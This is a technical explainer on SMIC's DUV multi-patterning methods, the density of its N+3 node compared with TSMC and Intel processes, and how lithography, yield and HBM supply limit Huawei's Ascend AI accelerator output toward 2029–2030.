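# Chinese lithography, process nodes and AI chip output in 2029–2030

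## What has to be estimated, and where lithography enters

Huawei and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) together produce most Chinese-made AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics group, designs the Ascend series, which outsells every other Chinese line. SMIC, the country's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), manufactures the chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as China's only foundry with a 7nm-class process, the generation of technology that current Ascend chips use.

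SMIC's main handicap is in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC prints its finest circuits with older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, so it has to pattern a single layer several times. Anyone projecting how much AI computing power China can produce in 2029 or 2030 has to judge what that method can achieve and when Chinese-built machines might replace it. They also have to estimate memory supply, packaging and chip design, which in some years matter more than lithography.

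### From wafer to accelerator

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes how the wafer is processed. The factory, or fab, deposits a thin film on the wafer and coats it with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. A scanner then shines light through a master plate to project the pattern of one layer onto the resist. Where the light lands, the resist becomes easier or harder to dissolve, depending on its type, so a developer can wash part of it away. Gases or chemical baths then etch the pattern into the film below. The fab also fires ions into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts. A chip has dozens of layers, and a wafer goes through thousands of steps, which can take more than three months. At the end, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into pieces called dies.

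To become an accelerator, a working logic die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. In the usual design, the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring (Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei). A logic die can be at most about 850 square millimetres, so designers put several in a package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026, has two logic dies of roughly 400 square millimetres each.

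### DUV, EUV and the names of nodes

Scanners can print smaller features with light of a shorter wavelength. The best DUV machines use lasers that emit at 193 nanometres and, according to ASML, can print features of 38 nanometres. *DUV vs. EUV* explains that these immersion machines have a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises the effective refractive index and so improves the resolution. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Lenses absorb it, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors. It is also hard to produce. ASML's source shoots droplets of molten tin through a chamber, flattens each with one laser pulse and vaporises it with another, 50,000 times a second.

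EUV's main benefit to a chipmaker is a simpler process. A fab with DUV machines can still make features finer than one exposure allows by multi-patterning, which means building a layer from several exposures or from thin spacers grown on a coarser pattern. According to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, EUV saves process steps and avoids the alignment errors that build up from one exposure to the next.

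A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Names such as "7nm" once referred to a dimension on the chip but are now only labels. SMIC calls its 7nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, with N+4 to follow. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, show that a single measurement can be very misleading. The tightest wiring in their N+3 sample is about 10% finer than in Intel's newest processors, yet N+3 only matches the overall density of N6, a process several generations old at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that leads the industry.

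### Huawei, SMIC and the export controls

Huawei was among TSMC's largest customers, and the only one on its first EUV process, until export controls ended this in late 2020. In 2023 Huawei returned to making its own phone processors, using SMIC's N+2 process. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, note that the two firms now depend on each other, since SMIC makes most of Huawei's chips and they share research. Ascend shipments in 2024 and 2025 are still a poor guide to how much SMIC can produce, because Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls. They also report that Huawei is building its own fabs, whose output would have to be added to SMIC's. Huawei's next accelerators, two versions of the Ascend 960,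 are due in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

The Dutch government has withheld the licence for EUV exports to China since 2019. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted equipment for advanced Chinese fabs. A year later, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) pointed out in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that SMIC could still import ASML's NXT:1980 immersion scanners, the type TSMC first used to make 7nm chips in volume. The Netherlands began to require licences for newer immersion models in September 2023, and the United States widened its equipment rules that October and again in December 2024. On 2 December it also restricted HBM, with full compliance due on 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China between those dates. They also found NXT:1980 scanners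 still going to some SMIC sites in September 2025.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would tighten the current rules by barring ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch government objected to the bill's reach (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that it would speed up Chinese work on competing machines (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). ASML has an interest in saying so, since about 20% of its 2026 sales are expected to come from China. For a projection, the servicing clause may matter more than the sales ban, because it would affect the scanners SMIC already has.

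### The estimate as a formula

For the silicon alone, a year's output is a product of three quantities:

**logic-limited output = wafers for AI × good dies per wafer × computing rate per die**

Wafers for AI are those used to make accelerators, which compete with phone processors for the same production lines. Good dies per wafer is the number of dies that fit on a wafer multiplied by the yield, the share of dies that work. The computing rate is usually given in H100-equivalents, a chip's theoretical peak rate divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design. This measure does not account for memory, networking and software limits, which can keep a chip below its peak rate.

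Memory sets a separate ceiling:

**memory-limited output = (memory supply ÷ memory per accelerator) × computing rate per accelerator**

Actual output is the lower of the two. Failures in final assembly reduce both.

An invented case gives a feel for the sizes. Suppose SMIC devotes 10,000 wafers a month to the Ascend 950 and half the dies work. About 140 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a wafer, which leaves 70 good ones, enough for 35 packages. Each package is worth roughly half an H100. Over a year, 120,000 wafers yield 4.2 million packages, or about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Now the memory: Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese suppliers will provide enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 units of the 950DT, the version of the chip that needs it. That is some 120,000 H100-equivalents, and no number of extra wafers would raise it. (Huawei escapes part of this limit by using up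 stockpiled foreign HBM and by selling another version, the 950PR, with slower memory that is easier to get. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend units of all kinds in 2026.)

The *swing factor* in such an estimate is the input whose plausible range changes the result most. To measure an input's effect, we move it from the low end of its plausible range to the high end, keep every other input at its central value, and divide the larger result by the smaller. If yield could be 30% to 60%, and wafers for AI could be 10,000 to 40,000 a month, then yield changes logic-limited output by a factor of two and wafers change it by a factor of four, so wafers are the swing factor. Even an essential input cannot be the swing factor if its value is known accurately or if it affects only the higher of the two ceilings. In the invented case, HBM limits output to 240,000 packages, so doubling both the yield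 of logic dies and the number of wafers would not add any accelerators.

### Density, yield and wafers

The test varies one input at a time, but changing nodes affects several at once. A report of SMIC's progress toward "5nm" may mean that SMIC can pack transistors more densely, that more of its dies work, or that its scanners can process more wafers. These affect different terms in the formula, and improving one can worsen another.

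A higher density, meaning more transistors per square millimetre, raises the computing rate of a die of a given size. The Kirin 9030, Huawei's first phone processor on N+3, has nearly the same area as its predecessor on N+2, but Ahmad and Wagner found that it has an extra processor core, six graphics units instead of four, and larger caches.

A dense process can still have a poor yield, especially on large dies, which are more likely to contain a defect. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that N+3 makes production-quality phone chips but argues that it isn't viable for data-centre chips, because their large dies would yield too poorly. Epoch AI places the Ascend 950's logic dies on N+3 and suggests that smaller dies might make this workable. It says Huawei probably cut them to 400 square millimetres to protect yield, from about 665 for each of the two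 dies in the previous flagship, the 910C. Mass production of the 950PR in early 2026 is evidence against the claim that N+3 can't be used for AI chips at all, but it doesn't show how many dies Huawei discards for each one it sells.

Wafer output depends on scanner time. Each additional pass over a layer uses more of it, so a fixed number of scanners finishes fewer wafers on a node that needs more passes. N+3 already requires far more aggressive multi-patterning than TSMC's comparable N6, and Epoch AI expects any further shrinking with DUV to lower throughput and raise cost.

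A new node can increase density without increasing total computing power. Epoch AI expects N+4 to be about 20% denser than N+3. If each die's computing rate rises in line with its transistor count, losing one-sixth of the good dies to lower yield or fewer wafers would cancel the gain. EUV machines would be very valuable to SMIC because they could improve density, yield and wafer output together.

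### Why 2028 is the dividing year

For now, the shortage of memory masks much of this. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei. The ratio falls to 11 by 2028 as those suppliers expand. Over the same two years, Nvidia's lead in computing rate per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to about 9 times. Epoch AI concludes that by 2028 the performance of each chip starts to replace the supply of memory as the limit on Huawei.

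Chip performance also affects how many wafers are needed. The limit that memory sets on total computing power depends on each accelerator's computing rate, so a faster chip gets more out of the same HBM. Huawei plans to quadruple that rate between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. With only 20% more density from N+4, and no gains from clock speed or design, each package would need about 3.3 times as much logic silicon. Epoch AI itself notes that pairing more logic with each gigabyte of memory could shift the bottleneck to SMIC's wafers.

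Some observers think wafers are already short. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production by the end of that year. Both may be right, since Huawei could have enough wafers while smaller designers wait behind it for capacity.

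SMIC's accounts do not settle the matter. The company as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James, and had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third. But *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) quotes co-chief executive Zhao Haijun crediting the third quarter to AI-related products that included power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, most of which do not need a 7nm-class process. Epoch AI's projections assume that HBM remains the binding limit through 2028. If wafers or packaging run short sooner, its figures for Chinese output become upper bounds, and lithography begins to determine the total before 2028.

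## How DUV machines print features finer than one exposure allows

The finest pattern a scanner can print depends on its light and its lens. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* sets out the relation, known as the Rayleigh formula. For a pattern of equal lines and gaps it gives the half-pitch, where pitch means the distance from one line to the same edge of the next:

**half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

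The numerical aperture (NA) describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but immersion scanners reach 1.35 by putting water under the lens. The factor k1 stands for everything else in the process, such as the resist, the angle of the illumination and corrections to the mask, which is the plate that carries the pattern. Engineers can lower k1 only as far as 0.25. A mask of fine parallel lines splits the light into several beams, and the lens must collect at least two of them to form an image. The beams spread further apart as the lines get closer together. At a k1 of 0.25, the two beams enter at opposite edges of the lens, so if the pattern were any finer, one of them would miss the lens.

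For an immersion DUV scanner, the half-pitch limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, which gives a pitch of 71.5 nanometres. Production needs some margin. ASML's figure of 38 nanometres for its best DUV machines corresponds to a pitch of 76 and a k1 of 0.27, while *Methods of Forming Semiconductor Structures* (2026), a US patent application, puts the practical minimum pitch at about 80. For a standard EUV scanner, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, the formula gives a half-pitch of 10 nanometres and a pitch of about 20. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) assumes a larger practical pitch of 26 nanometres.

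The formula limits how close together the lines can be, not how thin each one is. A fab can print a line and then etch it down to 20 nanometres or less, leaving a wide gap before the next line. Multi-patterning puts more lines into that gap.

### Dividing a layer between two masks

The most direct method is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). Design software assigns alternate lines of a layer to two masks, so a layer with a 40-nanometre pitch becomes two patterns with an 80-nanometre pitch. The fab exposes the wafer through the first mask and etches the lines into a hard film above the circuit layer. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, exposes it through the second mask, offset by half the mask's pitch, and etches the film again. The film now holds both sets of lines, and a final etch transfers them to the layer below.

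LELE's weakness is overlay, the error in aligning one exposure with earlier ones. Suppose the lines and gaps should all be 20 nanometres wide and the second exposure lands 3 nanometres too far to the right. The gaps then alternate between 23 and 17 nanometres. A larger error can make neighbouring lines touch, which shorts the circuit. *Adaptive Weighted Error-Correction Method Based on the Error Distribution Characteristics* gives the required overlay as below 3 nanometres for the 10nm node and below 2 for 7nm.

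Even with perfect alignment, the two sets of lines can differ. According to *Process Variability*, focus and dose vary independently from one exposure to the next. In a standard six-transistor memory cell, three gates come from the first exposure and three from the second, so transistors that should match may end up with different gate lengths.

A third or fourth litho-etch pass would reach a finer pitch, but each pass has to align with all the others. According to Siemens' *Comparing multi-patterning at 5nm*, these alignment problems have made self-aligned methods necessary at advanced nodes, whichever light the scanner uses. One such method, SALELE, is a modified form of LELE. Before printing the second set of lines, the fab coats the sides of the first set with a thin film, or spacer. The spacer's thickness sets the gap between neighbouring lines, even if the second exposure is slightly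 misaligned.

### From a pitch of 80 to 40 to 20

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) goes further and draws all the lines with a single exposure. Starting from a printed pitch of 80 nanometres, it works as follows:

1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 80, and the fab trims each to a width of 20. These temporary lines are the mandrels, or cores.
2. The fab deposits a film 20 nanometres thick, which covers the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them.
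3. An etch that cuts straight down removes the film from the tops and the floor. The film on the sides survives as spacers.
4. Another etch dissolves the mandrels. Each one leaves behind two spacers, so the pitch is now 40.
5. The fab uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) does this twice. To reach a pitch of 20 nanometres, the fab starts with mandrels 30 nanometres wide, still at a pitch of 80 nanometres, and deposits a 10-nanometre film. The first round leaves lines 10 nanometres wide at a pitch of 40 nanometres. The fab etches this pattern into a second core layer underneath to form new mandrels. A second 10-nanometre film then produces lines at a pitch of 20 nanometres, four for every line on the mask.

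In practice, the smallest pitch SAQP can produce is a quarter of the smallest pitch the scanner can print. Yang and colleagues use 20 nanometres for this limit, while the lithography blogger chentfred gives 19 nanometres in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*.

| Method | Exposures to draw the lines | Finest pitch with immersion DUV | What sets the gap between neighbouring lines |
|---|---|---|---|
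| Single exposure | 1 | 76–80 nm | The mask |
| LELE | 2 | about 40 nm | Alignment of the two exposures |
| SALELE | 2 | 38–40 nm | Spacer thickness |
| SADP | 1 | 38–40 nm | Mandrel width and spacer thickness |
| SAQP | 1 | 19–20 nm | Mandrel width and two spacer thicknesses |

On pitch alone, SAQP beats a single exposure on a standard EUV machine.

SADP requires an exposure at twice a layer's final pitch, and SAQP requires one at four times that pitch. The tightest metal layer on SMIC's N+3, known as M0, has a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. SADP cannot produce it because the exposure would need a pitch of 65 nanometres, which is below even the theoretical limit of one exposure. SAQP would need a pitch of 130 nanometres, which an immersion scanner prints easily. Three litho-etch passes could also reach 32.5 nanometres in theory, since each mask would have a pitch of 97.5 nanometres. But Ahmad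 and Wagner found that the widths of the M0 lines alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres, which is consistent with SAQP.

By their measurements, the next two metal layers, M1 and M2, have pitches of 38 and 40 nanometres. SADP can just produce these, because it starts from a pattern at twice the final pitch, or 76 and 80 nanometres. M4 to M6, at 80 to 82, are about as fine as a single exposure can print. The fins, the upright strips of silicon that form the transistors, sit on a grid of about 32 nanometres, which Ahmad and Wagner trace to mandrels at a pitch of 128. The pitches of the fins and M0 are both well above the 20 nanometres or so that SAQP can reach. M0 first needed SAQP on N+3, since its pitch on N+2 was about 40, within the range of double patterning.

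### Cutting lines into circuits

Spacers run the whole length of a mandrel and join at its ends, so SADP and SAQP leave long parallel loops. To make separate wires, the fab breaks the loops at chosen points with cut masks, which remove part of a line, or block masks, which shield part of the layer from the final etch. The Rayleigh formula applies to these masks too. Cuts that are too close together for one exposure have to go on different masks, so a dense layer can need several.

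The cuts account for most of the exposures in an SAQP layer. imec, a Belgian research centre, worked out how to make a metal layer with a pitch of 32 nanometres, almost the same as N+3's M0. With DUV alone, the layer needed SAQP and three block masks, or four exposures in all. Printed Electronics Now's *imec presents patterning solutions for n5 equivalent metal layers* (2017) calls this approach "cost-prohibitive and complex". For a finer layer at 24 nanometres, chentfred counts one mask for the mandrels and up to four for cuts and blocks.

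Chip designers who accept stricter design rules can use fewer masks. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen equipment maker that works closely with Huawei, has patented a related method in which the fab cuts the first spacers before growing the second. In *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, chentfred explains that this method needs only three DUV masks for a pitch of 28 nanometres if every break in a line falls on a diagonal grid. The next metal layer up, made by SADP with two cut masks, would also need three masks in total.

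Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* gives SMIC's number of exposures per layer as "apparently up to four", which matches imec's count for nearly the same pitch. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, available to subscribers, reconstructs N+3's complete set of masks from a Huawei phone chip. Without that data, it is reasonable to assume three to five exposures for an SAQP metal layer at these pitches, compared with one in imec's most ambitious EUV option.

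### How small errors add up

Spacers remove the alignment error between sets of lines, but they make every gap depend on the thickness of a film. In SAQP each mandrel gives rise to four lines and four gaps. If P is the mandrel pitch, m the mandrel width, and s1 and s2 the thicknesses of the first and second films, the four gaps are, in order:

**s1, m − 2·s2, s1, P − m − 2·s1 − 2·s2**

With the values used above (80, 30, 10 and 10), every gap is 10 nanometres. If the mandrel and both films each come out 1 nanometre too wide, the lines grow to 11 nanometres and the gaps become 11, 9, 11 and 5. The last gap loses half its width because the errors from all three steps add up there.

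Engineers call this unevenness *pitch walking*. Real errors are partly random, so they partly cancel. If the three dimensions vary independently, with standard deviations σm, σ1 and σ2, the standard deviation of the last gap is √(σm² + 4σ1² + 4σ2²). For SAQP at the 7nm node, imec required the first mandrels to be uniform to 0.5 nanometres, measured as three standard deviations, according to Semiconductor Digest. If a fab held both films to the same tolerance, the last gap would still vary by 1.5 nanometres on the same measure. Over-etching the spacers adds to this variation, according to an article on the industry site SemiWiki. Elsewhere, SemiWiki puts pitch walking from spacer schemes at a few to several percent at best. Pitch walking also makes later steps harder to control, since gaps of different widths etch at different rates.

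Overlay also matters for the cut masks, because a misplaced cut can sever a neighbouring line. SAQP partly solves this by defining alternate lines in different materials, so a fab can choose an etch that cuts one set and spares the other. A cut can then overlap neighbouring lines without damaging them, but the two sets need separate cut masks, which is one reason for the high mask count.

Alignment is harder to check in these processes. The traditional method compares images of marks in two layers, but the film stacks of SADP and SAQP reduce the contrast of those images, according to *CMOS Scaling for the 5 nm Node and Beyond*. Fabs can instead use a method based on diffraction, which depends less on the films.

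To estimate the combined effect, Yang and colleagues simulate each candidate process 100 times, with random changes in printed line width, mask position and film thickness. They test each resulting pattern for faults such as misplaced edges, incomplete cuts and poor contact with the layer above. They allow an edge to be out of place by 3 nanometres in one direction but only 0.5 in the other. These thresholds are exploratory and don't describe SMIC's process, but they show how little error a fab can tolerate once a layer depends on several films and masks.

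### Layout freedom or density

In a metal layer made by SAQP, the gaps in the sequence above become the wires, and the material between them becomes insulation. Half of the wires therefore have the width s1, the thickness of a film that is uniform across the wafer, so a designer can widen only the other half. *Choosing a SAMP process at 5nm and below* (Abercrombie, Ali and Hamed-Fatehy, 2019) compares the three self-aligned methods on this point. SADP allows any wire width but constrains spacing, SAQP allows different widths only in certain positions, and SALELE limits neither width nor spacing, because the scanner prints both sets of wires directly.

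The wires also have to run parallel, since they follow the sides of straight mandrels, so a signal has to move to another layer to turn a corner. Fins suit SAQP well because they repeat at a regular pitch over large areas, but wiring is less regular. *Methods of Forming Semiconductor Structures* gives the example of on-chip memory, whose usual first metal layer is hard to match with the lines SAQP produces.

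That application closely resembles one that chentfred attributes to SMIC, first filed in China in October 2024. Both describe a layer with two kinds of zone. SAQP makes the dense zones, with pitches of 24 to 38 nanometres, for logic such as processor cores. SALELE (which chentfred describes as plain LELE) makes the looser zones, with pitches of 38 to 200 nanometres, for memory and input-output circuits. The looser zones need not add masks. In the version chentfred analyses, the third mask both prints the second set of trenches in the loose zones and opens the first places to be blocked in the dense ones. The total is five masks, the same as chentfred's maximum for SAQP alone.

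A pitch of 24 nanometres would be a large step from N+3. chentfred calculates that a standard cell, the basic building block of a logic circuit, would be 156 nanometres high with five signal wires between two double-width power lines. Cells in TSMC's 3nm and 2nm processes are of similar height. But chentfred concludes that SMIC is giving up density for flexibility, because the looser zones take up more area and 24 nanometres is well above the 19 nanometres that SAQP allows. A projection that inferred the density of a TSMC 3nm chip from the 24-nanometre pitch would therefore be too high.

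A patent application only shows what a company has considered. SMIC's N+3 process is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. SMIC used SAQP on M0, which only makes short connections inside a cell. It went no further than the limit of double patterning on M2, which needs more layout freedom because it is the first layer that carries signals between cells.

### What each pass costs, and why TSMC moved to EUV

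Each exposure repeats the cycle from resist to etch, along with measuring the pattern and cleaning off leftover resist. Each round of spacers adds a deposition and two etches, one to shape the film and one to remove the mandrels. By a simple count, an SAQP layer with three block masks takes four exposures, two spacer depositions and about ten etching or removal steps, compared with one exposure and one or two etches for a single-exposure layer.

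Yang and colleagues' cost model uses the same elements. It adds the costs of masks, exposures, deposition, etching and inspection to a base cost for the method, then multiplies the sum by a penalty that rises as the pitch approaches the method's limit. They rate the relative cost of SAQP as medium and that of EUV as high. imec found the opposite for its 32-nanometre layer, where replacing the three DUV block masks with one EUV exposure cut the cost of the wafer by 20%, and using EUV for the whole layer saved more. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues rated one-dimensional patterns, meaning plain lines, while imec also counted the blocks. *Miniaturization of CMOS*, a 2019 review, supports this explanation. It puts the cost of three DUV exposures at about that of one EUV exposure, so a fourth would make EUV cheaper.

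Extra passes also take time. A common industry rule of thumb is that each mask adds a day to a day and a half in the fab. By that rule, a layer with four masks takes three to four and a half days longer than a layer with one, so engineers wait longer to learn whether a process change has worked. The delay doesn't by itself reduce the number of wafers a fab finishes each month, which depends on how long each wafer occupies the machines.

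TSMC also made its first 7nm process with DUV machines. *Miniaturization of CMOS* reports that EUV resists, masks and light source power were not yet good enough for volume production at the time. Double patterning was enough because TSMC kept its pitches moderate. Ahmad and Wagner put the tightest metal layers of N6, which inherited its pitches from the original 7nm process, at around 40 nanometres. Intel's first 10nm process relied on self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), which Tom's Hardware's *SMIC and Huawei could use quadruple patterning for China-made 5nm chips* calls a major reason the process failed.

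TSMC introduced EUV with N7+, a later version of its 7nm process, and used it again for 5nm. The timing fits the economics imec described. At 7nm, DUV could still make the metal layers with double patterning, but the tighter wiring of the next generation would have needed SAQP and several block masks on some layers. By then EUV was ready and could replace most of those steps. SMIC now faces the same problem but cannot buy EUV machines. Ahmad and Wagner expect that on N+4 its M2 layer would need SAQP too, and probably M1 unless SMIC gives up some routing freedom there.

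## Which node SMIC has reached, and how much density it can still add

SMIC publishes no roadmap that matches its N+3 process to a commercial generation such as 6nm or 5nm, so analysts cut open a phone's processor and measure the transistors and wires under an electron microscope. They then need a common scale to compare processes, because one process can be ahead of another on a single dimension and behind on the rest.

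### How to compare two nodes

Designers build logic from standard cells, which have a fixed height and sit in rows. A cell's area depends on its height and on the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates along the row. A cell must be tall enough to fit the fins that form its transistors and the wires that cross it, so the fin pitch and metal pitches limit how short it can be.

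The usual measure of density, the Bohr metric, is a weighted average of two common cells, a two-input NAND gate and a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit:

**density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop ÷ its area)**

N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 228 nanometres. A NAND gate has four transistors and is three gate pitches wide, including one for the gap that isolates it from its neighbour. Its area is therefore 3 × 57 × 228 square nanometres, which gives 103 million transistors per square millimetre. Flip-flops are denser and raise the average to 113 million.

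| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Tightest metal pitch (nm) | Density (million transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 252 | 40 | about 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 32.5 | 113 |
| TSMC N7 | 57 | 240 | 40 | about 91 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | 40 | 108 |
| TSMC N5 | 51 | 210 | 28 | about 138 |
| TSMC N3P | about 48 | varies | about 23 | about 224 |

The figures for N+3 and N6 come from Ahmad and Wagner. N+2's dimensions are derived from the percentage changes they report between N+2 and N+3. The estimate of N+2's density assumes that its cells have the same layout as N+3's, so that density is inversely proportional to gate pitch times cell height. TSMC advertised N6 as 18% denser than N7, which puts N7's density at about 91. The dimensions of N5 and N3P are commonly published values, and N3P's density is Epoch AI's figure. The Bohr metric works less well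 for N3P, which mixes cells with different numbers of fins.

N7 and N6 show why pitches alone are not enough. TSMC kept the same pitches and gained density through tighter layout rules.

### Two teardowns of the Kirin 9030

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 as the process SMIC used to make the Kirin 9030, the chip in the Mate 80 phones Huawei released in late 2025. It described N+3 as "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Before the report came out that December, observers had guessed that SMIC made the chip on a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2.

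In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner published detailed measurements of the same processor and of a MediaTek phone chip made on N6. They call N+3 a third-generation 7nm process. N+3 has the same gate pitch as N6 but is 5% denser because its cells are 12 nanometres shorter. SMIC shortened the cells partly by placing the gate's electrical contact directly above the active transistor, rather than to one side, as on N6. SMIC also fits five M0 wires between the power lines of each cell, compared with four on N6, so it needs the 32.5-nanometre pitch. The fin pitches are similar, at about 32 nanometres on N+3 and 34 on N6. SMIC's fins are taller and narrower, which normally helps a transistor carry more current and switch off more cleanly.

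The finished chip is also denser. One of the Kirin 9030's processor cores has almost the same design as its predecessor on N+2 but takes up about 22% less area. The smaller standard cell accounts for an 18% reduction, and better layout probably explains the rest. On-chip memory, which AI accelerators need in large amounts, shrank by a similar proportion. Part of that reduction was catching up, because N+2's memory cells were unusually large for a 7nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the densest memory cell on N+3 is about the size of TSMC's on N7 and N6.

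The two teardowns agree on N+3's place in the sequence. Its density is about 18% below that of N5, so calling it "5nm" would be generous. Heise interprets the TechInsights results as placing N+3 closest to improved 7nm processes such as N7, which slightly understates its density given the later measurements. For a projection, N6 is the best single match. Assuming N5 density for SMIC's current chips would overstate their transistor count by about 20%.

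### Why a tighter pitch than Intel's is not a better process

The tightest metal pitch in Intel's Panther Lake processors, made on its 18A process, is 36 nanometres, compared with 32.5 on N+3. But this comparison covers only M0, the wiring inside each cell, and 18A needs less wiring in that layer because power reaches the transistors from the back of the wafer, leaving the front free for signals. The process supports a pitch of 32 nanometres, but Ahmad and Wagner explain that Panther Lake mostly uses larger, faster cells that don't need it.

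By their figures, N+3 is 38% less dense than the high-density cells of Intel's 18A, which implies about 184 million transistors per square millimetre for those cells. Even 18A's high-performance cells reach about 164 million. 18A also has better transistors. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* points out that they are gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel and controls the current more tightly than it can on a fin. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* wrongly reports the 10% difference in metal pitch as a 10% lead in transistor density.

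N+3 is further behind on power than on density. Ahmad and Wagner compare the Kirin 9030's fastest core with Apple's latest low-power core. Apple's does 20% more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's does on 4.5 watts, or 5.4 times as much work per watt. Apple's core is made on a much newer TSMC process but is also better designed, so the comparison overstates how much of the gap is due to SMIC's process.

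Apple's M1 of 2020, made on N5, is a closer match. At a similar 4.5 watts, its fast core is 57% faster than Huawei's. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, mostly because of its design, and runs at a clock speed about 16% higher. A core that does more work per cycle would normally need more power at the same clock speed, so the difference in process probably accounts for more than that 16%. N+3 also didn't improve every core. The Kirin 9030's middle cores do 7% less integer work per watt than its predecessor's, and neither the middle nor the small cores held their rated top speeds.

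For AI chips, this weakens the link between density and computing speed. An accelerator can draw only as much power as its cooling can remove as heat. If each operation takes more energy, designers have to lower the clock speed or leave some transistors idle, so the chip computes more slowly than its transistor count would suggest.

### Why Huawei's density figures are higher

Huawei gives the density of the Kirin 9030 Pro as 155 million transistors per square millimetre, about 37% more than Ahmad and Wagner measured. The two figures describe the same silicon. He (2026), in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, sets out the company's formula (Tingbo He runs Huawei's chip business):

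**density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)**

With N+3's measured dimensions, the formula gives 2 ÷ (57 × 228), or 154 million transistors per square millimetre. It assumes two transistors, one of each electrical type, at every gate position. Real cells need some empty positions to isolate them from their neighbours, and the Bohr metric allows for that. Multiplying Huawei's figures by 0.74 converts them to the Bohr scale. Neither number is a chip's actual transistor count divided by its area, since cells don't fill the whole die. He estimates that they fill 68% of the area in Kirin processors.

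The choice of density formula matters most when comparing Huawei's figure with a foundry's. Huawei's formula gives 155 million transistors per mm² for N+3 and about 187 for N5, so N+3 is less dense than N5. Comparing Huawei's 155 with the 138 usually given for N5 would wrongly make N+3 look denser.

### What N+4 and N+5 could add

Ahmad and Wagner used their measurements to work out what SMIC could still do without EUV. The most likely first step for N+4 is a shorter cell. If SMIC goes back from five M0 wires to four, the cell height could fall from 228 nanometres to 198. To fit the transistors into the shorter cell, SMIC would have to halve the gap between the two types of transistor, as Intel did on Intel 4 and TSMC did on its 3nm family. SMIC could also cut the gate pitch from 57 nanometres to 54, roughly the pitch Intel reached without EUV on its 10nm process.

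Together these changes give 138 million transistors per square millimetre, which is 21.5% more than N+3 and about the same as N5. Epoch AI's estimate of 20% more, or 137 million, is so close that the two estimates are probably not independent.

The shorter cell needs an M2 pitch of about 35 nanometres to keep enough signal wires, so that layer would move to SAQP. M1 could avoid SAQP if its pitch were relaxed to 54 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own but expect the combination to take longer than the move from N+2 to N+3 and to leave a smaller margin for error. SMIC's equipment adds to the difficulty. According to Heise, the newest scanner that ASML may sell to China has an overlay error of 1.6 nanometres, compared with less than 1 nanometre for ASML's best immersion machine.

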